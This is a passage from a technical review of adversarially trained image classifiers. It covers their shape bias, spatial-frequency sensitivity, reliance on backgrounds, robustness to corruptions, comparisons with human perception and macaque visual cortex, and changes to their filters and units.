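| Network | Shape bias, standard | Shape bias, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% |

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise simply because a model gives fewer texture answers. Gavrikov and colleagues' figures show that shape answers also increased. The Salman ResNet-50 labelled 17.4% of all cue-conflict images by shape at ε = 0 and 44.0% at ε = 3, compared with 77.6% for people. The other two architectures also reached 43% to 44%, and L∞ training at 4/255 gave similar results.

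According to Chen and colleagues, Zhang and Zhu found in 2019 that, on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10, robust networks rely heavily on shape. ImageNet was a harder test because texture helps distinguish its roughly 150 four-legged species.

Some other training methods produce a stronger shape bias than adversarial training does. Stylized ImageNet uses style transfer to replace the texture of each ImageNet photograph with that of a painting. Chen and colleagues report a shape bias of 81.4% for a ResNet-50 trained only on these images. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) reports an even higher shape bias from training on stylised edge drawings.

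Salman and colleagues found that their robust networks did better than standard ones on Stylized ImageNet, both when tested directly and after fine-tuning on it. They also found that networks trained on Stylized ImageNet transferred less well to other datasets than adversarially trained networks did. Ignoring texture is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason robust features transfer well.

A shape-biased network can also have more texture detectors than a standard one, so its shape bias does not mean that its individual units detect shapes. After adversarial training, Chen and colleagues' GoogLeNet had 34% more units that responded to textures and 20% fewer that responded to whole objects. They count this shift towards simple patterns as one of several "simplicity biases". When they switched off AlexNet's units one at a time, the standard network's texture units mattered almost twice as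 much for answering by texture as for answering by shape. In the robust network, texture units mattered about equally for both. Robust networks probably answer by shape because they combine simple patterns differently.

### Doubts about the cue-conflict score

Style transfer fills the whole picture, including the background, with the second object's texture. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that shape bias rose in every model as the background texture became less noticeable. With clean backgrounds, most models favoured shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture outside the object, which raised the shape bias of standard networks about as much as training on stylised images did in the ordinary test. The shape-bias score therefore depends partly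 on how well a network ignores texture around the object.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) raises two further objections. The texture in these images often includes colour and parts of the outline from the second object, so a "texture" answer may be based partly on shape. Participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

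The ratio can also hide large changes in what a network recognises. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measures sensitivity to shape and to texture separately. A newer, non-adversarial training recipe raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity from 0.563 to 0.853 and its texture sensitivity from 0.568 to 0.678, but its preference for shape fell from 22.2% to 19.8% in one version of the cue-conflict score.

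These objections weaken the absolute scores more than the trend across budgets, because every Salman network was tested on the same images. But they still affect what the trend means, because training with a larger budget may mainly teach a network to ignore fine texture anywhere in the picture. That would raise its score even if it used the object's overall outline no more than before.

### Preferring shape and recognising it

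Chen and colleagues also tested images from which they had removed one of the two cues, using only photographs that both the standard and the robust network had originally classified correctly. First they cut each photograph into a grid of 4, 16 or 64 pieces and shuffled them, which destroys the object's outline but keeps most of its texture. The standard ResNet-50 still recognised 58.0% of these images, while the ε = 3 network recognised 34.5%. The robust network therefore depends more on how the parts of an image fit together, a result that does not rely on style transfer.

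When they removed texture instead, the robust ResNet-50 did better than the standard one. It recognised 53.9% of images reduced to pure black and white, against 17.0% for the standard network, and 22.3% of silhouettes, against 4.0%. The gap was smaller on stylised images, at 15.6% against 10.7%. The robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard GoogLeNet on stylised images (12.5% against 13.7%), despite its much stronger shape bias.

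The table gives Gavrikov and colleagues' results for the Salman ResNet-50s on a wider range of alterations. The figures are the percentages of images classified correctly into the 16 categories. People saw each image for only a fifth of a second.

| Alteration | ε = 0 | ε = 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour removed | 97.2 | 92.8 | 88.7 |
| Silhouette | 48.1 | 60.6 | 75.3 |
| Stylised | 34.4 | 41.8 | 47.1 |
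| Edges only | 23.8 | 25.6 | 87.1 |
| Sketch | 61.3 | 59.4 | 91.6 |
| Blurred (low-pass) | 39.0 | 40.3 | 56.1 |
| Fine detail only (high-pass) | 33.7 | 26.2 | 46.4 |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6 | 32.1 | 66.1 |
| Random noise | 38.0 | 26.1 | 55.4 |
| Rotated | 73.9 | 63.8 | 84.5 |

Sketches and edge drawings contain little except shape, yet the robust network recognises them only about as well as the standard network does, and far less well than people do. It does clearly better than the standard network on silhouettes, but that set has only 160 images, so the 12.5-point gain means 20 more images recognised correctly.

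A model with a stronger preference for shape is therefore not necessarily better at recognising it. The standard XCiT-S12, a transformer about the size of ResNet-50, labels only 25.6% of cue-conflict images by shape, but it is more accurate than the ε = 3 ResNet-50 on silhouettes, edges, sketches and stylised images. Its accuracy on stylised images is 57.8%. L∞ training at 4/255 lowered that accuracy to 48.8%, even though it raised the share of cue-conflict images labelled by shape to 46.8%.

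### Fine detail and spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image. A dark animal against a bright sky produces mostly low frequencies, while fur and thin lines produce high ones. The usual unit is cycles per image, so a pattern of 50 cycles changes from light to dark and back 50 times across the image.

When images are blurred so that only low frequencies remain, the ε = 3 ResNet-50 does about as well as the standard network, although it is less accurate on ordinary photographs. When only high frequencies (fine detail) remain, it scores 7.5 points lower than the standard network. Both results suggest that it relies more on coarse information. A 2023 study by Li and others also concluded that robust networks depend mainly on low frequencies. The type of budget matters too. A ResNet-50 trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255 scored 30.7% on fine detail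 alone, compared with 26.2% for the L2 network, but did slightly worse than the L2 network on blurred images.

Gavrikov and colleagues explain shape bias in terms of spatial frequency. Texture consists largely of high frequencies, which carry fine detail, whereas an object's overall shape depends on low ones. If adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, the network will rely less on texture, and in cue-conflict images the main alternative is shape.

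A network that ignores high frequencies should resist noise at those frequencies. Chen et al. cite Yin et al. (2019) as evidence that robust networks can do better on images with such noise.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise at chosen frequencies instead of removing them:

1. Convert ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduce their contrast to 20%.
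2. Add random noise confined to one octave, a range whose highest frequency is twice its lowest. The test covers seven octaves, centred between 1.75 and 112 cycles per image.
3. For each octave, find the noise strength that reduces accuracy on the 16 categories to 50%.
4. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the seven results. Its width shows over how many octaves noise does serious damage.

For 14 people, the curve was one octave wide and centred near 40 cycles per image. For 76 networks, it was between 2.3 and 6.0 octaves wide. Subramanian and colleagues report that it widened as the L2 budget grew, which took the Salman ResNet-50s further from human vision. Their fitted curves imply these values:

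| Training budget ε | Width (octaves) | Centre (cycles per image) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 39 |
| 0.03 | 3.9 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 30 |

The centre does not clearly shift, and the widening depends mainly on the last two rows. The experiment used only five noise strengths, including zero, so the fits are coarse, and several unrelated networks have exactly the same fitted curve. The paper is also inconsistent. The width at ε = 0.25 exceeds its stated maximum for all 76 networks, and it gives a width of 5.98 octaves at ε = 1 although its supplement excludes the networks trained at ε = 1, 3 and 5, which scored below 50% even without noise.

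They probably failed at that point because of the low contrast. Reducing contrast to 20% divides the L2 distance between any two images by five, so a budget of 3 covers the same fraction of that distance as a budget of 15 would at full contrast. Features that were strong enough to survive training at ε = 3 may then be too faint for the network to use. This would also explain the largest drop in the table of alterations, from 83.6% to 32.1% on images with reduced contrast.

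Low contrast may also make the curve look wider than it is. A network that scores 90% without noise has to lose 40 points to reach the 50% threshold, but one that scores 55% has to lose only five, so even mild sensitivity to an octave can be enough. Subramanian and colleagues got similar curves when they measured the threshold relative to each network's accuracy without noise, but they checked only some of the networks.

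The noise results do not contradict the filtering results, because a network can recognise objects mainly from coarse forms and still lose accuracy when noise at other frequencies disturbs it. However, the noise results do cast doubt on a simple link between frequency and shape bias. Across all 76 networks, those with wider curves tended to have a weaker shape bias, yet adversarial training appears to increase both curve width and shape bias.

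### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without being part of the object, like water behind a duck. Such a feature can be highly robust, because turning a lake into a forest takes a far larger perturbation than any of these budgets allows. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can make networks rely more on spurious features.

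Their theory concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose a core feature equals the correct value y exactly, and a spurious feature equals y plus some random error. Without attacks, the best model gives the core feature a weight of 1 and ignores the other. An attack can shift a prediction by the following amounts:

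| Weights (core, spurious) | Shift under an L2 budget | Shift under an L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | ε | ε |
| ½, ½ | 0.71 ε | ε |

When a model uses both features, an attacker with an L2 budget must divide the perturbation between them. This benefit grows with ε, while the harm from the spurious feature's random error stays the same, so using both is worthwhile when the budget is large enough. An attacker with an L∞ budget can change both features fully at once, so using both doesn't help unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If it equals 3y plus an error, a weight of ⅓ is enough to predict y, and the attack shifts the prediction by only ε/3.

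Moayeri and colleagues proved a formula for the loss under attack that covers any number of correlated Gaussian features. When they minimised this loss numerically for five features, reliance on the three spurious ones rose with an L2 budget. With an L∞ budget, it rose only after they increased the scale of the spurious features. The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs, which is rarely true of pixels.

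They then tested 20 robust networks trained on full ImageNet, with two architectures (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and five budgets each for L2 and L∞. They used ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, to compare accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Nine of the ten L2-trained networks and five of the ten L∞-trained ones lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than the standard network did. The standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the one trained at ε = 5 lost 18.9%.

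The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each frozen network and compared its accuracy on matching and mismatched images. All ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap than the standard network. The gap grew almost steadily with the budget in both datasets.

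The Waterbirds result has another possible explanation. Robust features transfer poorly to detailed photographs of birds, so a new classifier may rely on the background because the network provides too little detail about the bird. The result would then be due more to a loss of useful features than to a stronger response to backgrounds.

A noise test on the original ImageNet classifiers avoids this problem. Moayeri and colleagues added noise either to the region that identifies the object or to its surroundings and compared the damage, adjusting for each network's general sensitivity to noise. As the L2 budget rose, the object region became less important relative to the surroundings. L∞ training did not have this effect across the full 1,000 classes, though it did after fine-tuning on ten broad classes. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 similar classes, a smaller change can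 make a background fit the wrong class, so backgrounds count as small-scale features.

Spurious features can even improve robustness. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint predicted the class. Strengthening the link between tint and class raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised clean accuracy, as long as the test images kept the same link.

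A greater reliance on backgrounds is compatible with a stronger shape bias. Cue-conflict images test whether a network favours shape or texture, and a background can influence a network through its broad colours and layout, which adversarial training tends to preserve.

### Corrupted images and unfamiliar scenes

If shape bias made recognition more reliable in general, accuracy on altered images should rise with the budget. Geirhos and colleagues averaged accuracy over 17 kinds of alteration for the Salman ResNet-50s:

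| Training budget ε | Average accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 0.203 |
| 1 | 54.7% | 0.224 |
| 3 | 53.0% | 0.239 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 0.240 |

Average accuracy hardly changes up to ε = 1 and then falls, but the average combines large gains and large losses. Between ε = 0 and ε = 3, accuracy rises by 27 points on cue-conflict images and falls by 52 points on images with reduced contrast. Gavrikov and colleagues noticed that accuracy tends to fall when an alteration changes an image's mix of frequencies, as noise and reduced contrast do, and to stay about the same or improve when the mix remains close to that of ordinary photographs. They list blurring among the harmful alterations, but their figures show slight gains on blurred images for two of the three L2 networks at ε = 3.

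Adversarial training did not consistently improve accuracy on ImageNet-C, a collection of 15 common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Chen and colleagues found that training at ε = 3 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 56.9% to 48.8% and GoogLeNet's from 58.3% to 38.8%, but raised AlexNet's from 35.1% to 44.9%. Moayeri and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed at a roughly constant fraction of clean accuracy in all their ResNets.

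That fraction did fall for robust networks on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet-C to backgrounds, because ImageNet-C leaves objects in their usual settings. But ObjectNet also varies the viewpoint and the rotation of objects, and the ε = 3 ResNet-50 is clearly worse than the standard one at recognising rotated images, so backgrounds may explain only part of the fall.

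The last column of the table measures whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same images. Let o be the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and let e be the share expected by chance from their accuracies:

```
error consistency  =  (o − e) / (1 − e)
```

Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images by chance alone, so the score measures only agreement beyond that. The score rises with the budget even while accuracy falls, so robust networks seem to misclassify some of the same images as people do. The size of the effect is uncertain because a second standard ResNet-50, from a different source, scored 0.208 in the same comparison, and the gap between the two standard networks is about half the rise from ε = 0 to ε = 5.

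## Comparisons with human vision and brain recordings

Robust networks misclassify some of the same images as people do, but this is weak evidence that they process images in the same way. Engstrom and colleagues argued that training a network to ignore small perturbations, which people barely notice, should give it more of the invariances of human vision, meaning the changes to an image that leave the response the same. The network should then also tend to use features similar to those people use.

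Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore some small changes that people ignore, but the network may still ignore large changes that people would notice at once. A fair comparison with human vision therefore has to go beyond the training perturbations. Researchers can alter an image drastically while keeping the network's response fixed, then ask whether people still recognise it. They can also look for a change that switches the network's answer and check whether it switches people's answers too. They can make similar comparisons inside the visual system using recordings from monkeys.

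### Recognising a network's metamers

Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks instead of people. They used the inversion procedure, but matched every activation at a chosen stage of the network, and repeated this for stages from the first layers to the final class scores.

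Each synthetic image started as noise and was adjusted over 24,000 gradient steps to match the network's activations for one of 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 in each of 16 categories. An image was kept only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of randomly paired images match each other, and if the network put it in the same category as the photograph. Online participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of 16 category icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people recognised 88.8% of ordinary photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

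For ten standard networks, human recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the final stage. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, although the network classified them as easily as the original photographs.

Feather and colleagues then tested five adversarially trained networks. Three were ResNet-50s, trained at an L2 budget of 3 and at L∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and two were AlexNets, one trained at an L2 budget of 1. People recognised each network's metamers significantly more often than those of its standard counterpart. The type of training accounted for more than 85% of the variation that other factors did not explain. That figure reflects how consistent the benefit was across 20 participants, not how many more images they recognised.

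People still recognised late-stage metamers much less often than photographs. They recognised metamers from the last stage of the ε = 1 AlexNet about as often as those from only the third convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on random perturbations. Choosing among 16 icons also made the task easier, since a vague outline can be enough to pick the right one.

Training on random perturbations of the same size, which served as a control, did not give the same benefit as adversarial training. Feather and colleagues also added a smoothness term to the search for a standard AlexNet's metamers. This made the metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as the robust network's. Shape bias does not explain the benefit either, because the metamers of networks trained on Stylized ImageNet were no more recognisable than those of standard networks.

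### Invariances that belong to one network

If people cannot recognise a network's metamers, the network might have learned invariances that all networks share and people lack, or invariances of its own. To distinguish between these explanations, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did significantly better on those from robust ResNet-50s. Across 219 stages of various networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

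Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from invariances peculiar to one network, and adversarial training removes some of them. Nanda and colleagues likewise found on CIFAR-10 that two robust networks share far more invariances than two standard ones. Individual people might also have invariances that others don't share, but nobody can currently test this because it would require matching the activity of a whole brain. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gap, because ordinary changes to training and architecture reduced the gap so much.

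Models that are similarly robust can also differ in how recognisable their metamers are to people. Feather and colleagues compared two modified AlexNets that resisted attacks about equally well. One smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution. The other began with a fixed block of filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex, with noise added to the block's responses. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often.

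### Changing what people see

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested whether image changes that alter a robust network's answer also alter people's answers. It used ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet at ε = 0, 1, 3 and 10 to design perturbations with L2 lengths of up to 30 in the main tests. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly across the image, changes every pixel value by about 20 grey levels out of 255. Random perturbations of that length do not disturb recognition, and the L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories in Restricted ImageNet.

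Perturbations generated with the standard network hardly changed people's answers. With perturbations of length 30 generated with the network trained at ε = 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. This figure alone could mean that the images had just become unrecognisable, since a person guessing among nine categories would also miss the original 89% of the time.

The targeted version of the experiment, which used the network to move each image towards a particular category, is more informative. People chose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category, under the same limit on the size of the change, had no effect. The method also worked on pictures from the internet (55%) and on pure noise (70%), though for some targets the images made from noise were unconvincing.

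People were less sensitive than the networks. They needed a perturbation about twice as long to be disrupted as much as a second robust network, which was trained with the same budget but different random starting weights. The perturbations were also much larger than those in adversarial training, ten times the budget for ε = 3. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that at lengths above 20, pasting in a target object can change people's answers without any network. The blending test does not rule out this alternative, because it spread the target photograph thinly over the whole image. The results therefore show that robust networks can find efficient, meaningful changes to an image, but they do not show that invisible changes fool people.

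*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studied differences between people by generating images near the borders between a network's categories, where people may see different things. It also used a limited amount of behavioural data to match networks to individual people's judgements.

### Predicting responses in the visual cortex

Visual signals in the primate brain pass through a series of areas that includes V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). V1 neurons respond mostly to simple local patterns such as edges, while IT neurons respond to complex shapes and objects. To compare a network with a brain area, researchers record neurons while an animal views many images, fit a linear map from one layer's activations to the neurons' responses, and test how well the map predicts responses to new images.

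Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, tested how well networks predict the responses of 166 macaque V1 neurons to 6,250 natural and synthetic images. A Salman ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 predicted the responses significantly better than a standard ResNet-50, and so did a ResNet-18 trained with a small L∞ budget of 0.5/255. Across 40 networks, the correlation between accuracy under attack and V1 prediction was 0.77. Some of this correlation must come from the difference between the 26 standard and 14 robust networks, so it does not show that each further gain in robustness improves the prediction.

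Robust networks may match better because they respond less to fine detail. Kong and colleagues showed each network striped patches and found the stripe width each unit preferred. Both standard and robust networks had too many units tuned to the finest stripes, but the robust ones had more units tuned to medium stripes, as V1 does. On a score where higher means closer to V1, the ResNet-50 rose from 0.763 to 0.817 and the ResNet-18 from 0.771 to 0.790. The ResNet-18 difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the test.

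### The spectrum of the representation

Kong and colleagues also compared eigenspectra. An eigenspectrum lists how much a set of responses varies along each of its principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation, in decreasing order. In V1, the variance of component n falls roughly as a power law:

```
variance of component n   ∝   n^(−α)
```

If α = 1, the hundredth component has 1% of the variance of the first. If α = 0.5, it has 10%, so later components, which tend to carry finer details of the image, make up much more of the response. A theory by Stringer and others predicts that when α is below 1, tiny changes to an image can cause unlimited changes in the response.

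The exponent was about 1 in both mouse and macaque V1. In the two pairs of networks, adversarial training raised the exponent at every layer, but it stayed well below 1. This fits the theory, since the robust networks were still partly vulnerable. But across all 40 networks, the exponent correlated only weakly with robustness (0.36), and this result depended on the regression method used to choose each network's most V1-like layer. The exponent and robustness need not change together, because the spectrum describes variation across many photographs, while an attack exploits a single direction around one photograph.

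Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, found that the spectrum also does little to explain the better V1 predictions. They split the prediction error into one term per principal component:

```
prediction error  =  W₁·E₁(p) + W₂·E₂(p) + …
```

Wᵢ is the share of the neurons' responses that lies along the network's component i, and Eᵢ(p) is roughly the fraction of that share still unexplained after fitting the map to p images. Eᵢ depends only on the spectrum and falls fastest for components with large variance. A network can therefore predict neurons better either because its spectrum changes or because its main components align better with the neurons' responses.

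To separate these causes, Canatar and colleagues combined the spectrum of a standard ResNet-50 with the alignment of one trained at ε = 3, and vice versa, and calculated the error for each combination. The robust network's alignment gave a lower V1 error with either spectrum. In the early stages, where the robust network predicted V1 better, swapping the spectra made almost no difference. Adversarial training seems to help mainly by changing which differences between images the leading components represent.

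The benefit did not extend to the later areas V2, V4 and IT, where the robust and standard networks had about the same total error. The robust network's error was concentrated in fewer components, however. For example, a total error of 0.4 can come from four components contributing 0.1 each or from one component contributing all of it. The V1 and V2 data covered responses to only 135 texture images, but the V1 result agrees with what Kong and colleagues found using a larger set of images.

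### How sensitive neurons are

Predicting responses to ordinary photographs does not test whether a neuron and a network unit react alike to a small perturbation. Guo and colleagues measured this in macaque IT by attacking the neurons themselves:

1. Record responses at 21 sites in IT while a monkey views photographs and perturbed versions of them.
2. Train a robust network further until it predicts the responses at each site.
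3. Use that network to design perturbations that should change one site's response as much as possible.
4. Show the new images to the monkey and repeat, over six days in total.

Guo and colleagues divided each IT site's average change in response by how much its response normally varied between photographs, and did the same for network units. IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the last layer before the classifier of a standard ResNet-50. Units in a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-50-4 trained at ε = 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The true gap between these adversarially trained units and the IT sites is probably larger, because the researchers could attack the networks directly but had to attack the neurons through an imperfect model.

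Even small perturbations had large effects on IT. Perturbations with an average length of 4 raised a site's response to an image from its least preferred category to the level it showed for its most preferred category. Perturbations of length 10 raised it to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category. People asked to detect perturbations of length 1 were right 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

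By this measure, units in robust networks are more stable than neurons, although people's category judgements are more stable than those of the networks. A decision that combines many neurons could cancel changes that affect only some of them, and Guo and colleagues suggest an error-correcting mechanism of this kind. They also raise the possibility that primate recognition is less robust than it seems. The 2023 experiment on category shifts partly supports this for larger perturbations.

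*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single sites to chosen patterns of activity across a group of IT sites. In three monkeys, subtle perturbations typically moved activity in the intended direction by 2.7 times its normal variation, about two and a half times the unintended change for a single image. The network predicted fairly well which patterns would be easiest to produce but overestimated the size of the effect.

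*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compared models that were built on different networks but predicted brain responses to ordinary images with similar accuracy. At a test budget of 5, the predictions of models built on robust networks were much more stable, and the directions in which they changed most easily were more like the brain's.

### Whether a larger budget keeps helping

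A larger budget improves the match with people and neurons only up to a point. In the category-shift experiment, Gaziv and colleagues found that a network trained at ε = 1 was much less effective than one trained at ε = 3. Raising ε to 10 did not noticeably improve agreement between people and networks. The smallest perturbation that gave people a 10% chance of choosing the target rose from 9 for the ε = 3 network to 11 for the ε = 10 network, a difference small enough that another training run might reverse it.

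Guo and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained with different budgets to inferior temporal (IT) cortex using centered kernel alignment (CKA), linear prediction of responses, and how well perturbations designed on a layer worked on real neurons without any fitting. In the network trained at ε = 2, the same layer matched IT best on all three measures. At larger budgets, the layer most like IT was deeper in the network. If a comparison fixes the layer in advance, this shift could therefore look like a better or worse match to IT.

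The budget seems to matter less for V1, since Kong and colleagues found better predictions over a wide range of budgets. Error consistency with people, described in the previous section, barely changed between ε = 3 and ε = 5. A budget of 2 or 3 therefore seems to be enough for most of the benefit on full ImageNet. Larger budgets probably start to remove details that people and IT neurons use, which would fit the loss of accuracy on similar classes.

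Metamers give less information about the best L2 budget, because the networks differ in architecture and type of attack. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between robustness and how well people recognised the final-stage metamers, which was not significant. In their speech-recognition networks, perturbing a representation modelled on the inner ear gave more recognisable metamers than perturbing the raw sound wave. Distance between pixel values may likewise be a poor approximation of what people ignore in images.

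### Different measures, noise and blur

Whether robust networks count as more brain-like depends heavily on the measure. People could not recognise late-stage metamers from several standard networks, including those ranked first, second and fourth in a leading ranking of brain prediction at the time. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between that ranking's scores and metamer recognition for any of the four visual areas. The metamer test alone cannot show that a model is brain-like, because a model that merely copied the pixels would pass it perfectly. Canatar and colleagues note that the order of networks in a prediction test can change with the number of images used to fit the map, since small components need more data before they contribute.

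*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses a measure that focuses on the information used for classification, and its results are less favourable to robust networks. It compared nine robust ImageNet networks from the public ranking by Croce and colleagues with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. Networks trained in similar ways closely resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.69, but they matched the brain poorly. Robust training can therefore lead networks towards a shared representation that differs from the brain's. The ranking's ImageNet attacks use L∞ budgets, so the result may not hold for networks trained against L2 attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, as its title indicates.

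Noise or blur might also produce some of the same gains without adversarial training. Kong and colleagues cite work showing that training on Gaussian noise also makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, and that training on blurred faces produces filters for coarser patterns. A preference for coarser patterns went along with better V1 predictions, so part of the V1 gain could come from this preference alone. Kong and colleagues doubt that smoothing is enough for robustness, because networks with a front end modelled on V1 resisted only small attacks and did worse than adversarially trained ones against larger attacks. Blur may also play a role in the metamer results, since smoothing the activations in the modified AlexNet helped, though mostly at intermediate stages and little at the end.

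Feather and colleagues' control rules out random noise only at the strength they used. Noise with an L2 length of 3 is so faint that it has little effect on a network. Kaur and colleagues obtained recognisable gradients with noise about 65 times as long, so stronger noise might also produce recognisable metamers. Even then, the representations might differ from those produced by adversarial training. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that adding noise to a network's responses, as in biological neurons, makes it more robust but arranges its representations differently from adversarial training.

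## Filters, units and sparse features inside the layers

Comparisons with people and monkeys test a network's final answer or a whole layer at once. To see how adversarial training changes smaller parts of the network, researchers study the weights in single filters, the images that activate single units, and directions in a layer that combine many units. These studies can also help show whether robust training mostly cleans up the features a standard network already has, as the feature purification theory predicts, or replaces some of them.

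### Filters at different depths

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared 71 robust networks from the public ranking by Croce and colleagues with standard networks of the same 13 architectures. The ranking tests these networks at L∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The comparison covers 3 × 3 filters, which have nine weights each:

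1. Discard filters whose weights are all close to zero, and rescale the rest so that the largest weight in each has size 1.
2. Find the nine principal components of all the filters together. These are basic 3 × 3 patterns, and every filter is a weighted sum of them.
3. For each pattern, compare how often robust and standard filters contain a given amount of it.

```
divergence  =  sum over patterns i of   wᵢ · Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ) · log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)
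```

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the distributions of pattern i in the two groups of filters, and wᵢ is the share of the variation that the pattern explains. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical.

The measured difference between standard and robust filters was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and only 0.01 on ImageNet. On the CIFAR datasets, the filters differed most in the first layer and in the last fifth of the network. Most of the deepest filters in standard networks looked like simple blurs, while those in robust networks were more varied. Across all three datasets, a single pattern explained 67% of the variation among standard filters and 39% among robust ones.

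Many first-layer filters in the robust CIFAR networks only mixed the colour channels of one pixel. Such a filter followed by a ReLU acts as a threshold, and Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that this removes small perturbations from parts of the image. Activation maps from one robust network showed this effect.

Robust training may still change ImageNet networks despite the near-zero result. The analysis left out their first layers, which use larger filters. The ImageNet networks also averaged about 2 million filters each, compared with 9 million for the CIFAR networks, and the standard ones already used theirs well. A large CIFAR-10 network has spare filters that robust training can use, while an ImageNet network may have few. Two networks can also combine the same mix of 3 × 3 patterns into quite different features.

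Chen and colleagues did examine first layers on full ImageNet, in the networks they trained at an L2 budget of 3. The robust AlexNet's 11 × 11 filters were visibly smoother than the standard ones, and its edge detectors were more often black and white. To measure smoothness across all convolutional layers, they used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights:

| Network | Average total variation, standard | Average total variation, ε = 3 |
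|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 |

ResNet-50, the network used for most of the evidence on L2 budgets, is the exception, because its filters became slightly rougher. Nearly all of them are 1 × 1 or 3 × 3, so a single filter has little room to be smooth, and any smoothing would have to come from the combined effect of several layers.

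Smooth filters seem to block noise in AlexNet. When Chen and colleagues added faint Gaussian noise to photographs, the standard network's first-layer activation maps became rougher, while the robust network's hardly changed. Part of the robust AlexNet's resistance to noise therefore arises in the first layer, which detects nothing more complex than edges.

### What single units respond to

Chen and colleagues labelled units with Network Dissection, which compares the area where a unit is active with areas that people have outlined and named in the same images. Each concept's score is the overlap of the two areas divided by the total area they cover, and the unit gets the label of the highest-scoring concept. The roughly 1,400 concepts include colours, textures, object parts and whole objects.

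The robust GoogLeNet's shift towards textures, described earlier, was part of a wider move to simple patterns. The number of colour detectors roughly doubled in both GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Across the three architectures, between 10% and 15% of the units switched to detecting colours or textures, and the largest changes were often in later layers. AlexNet lost 30 dog detectors, 13 cat detectors and 11 person detectors, and gained 40 sky detectors and 12 ceiling detectors. One would expect AlexNet to lose dog detectors if a budget of 3 removes the details that separate breeds.

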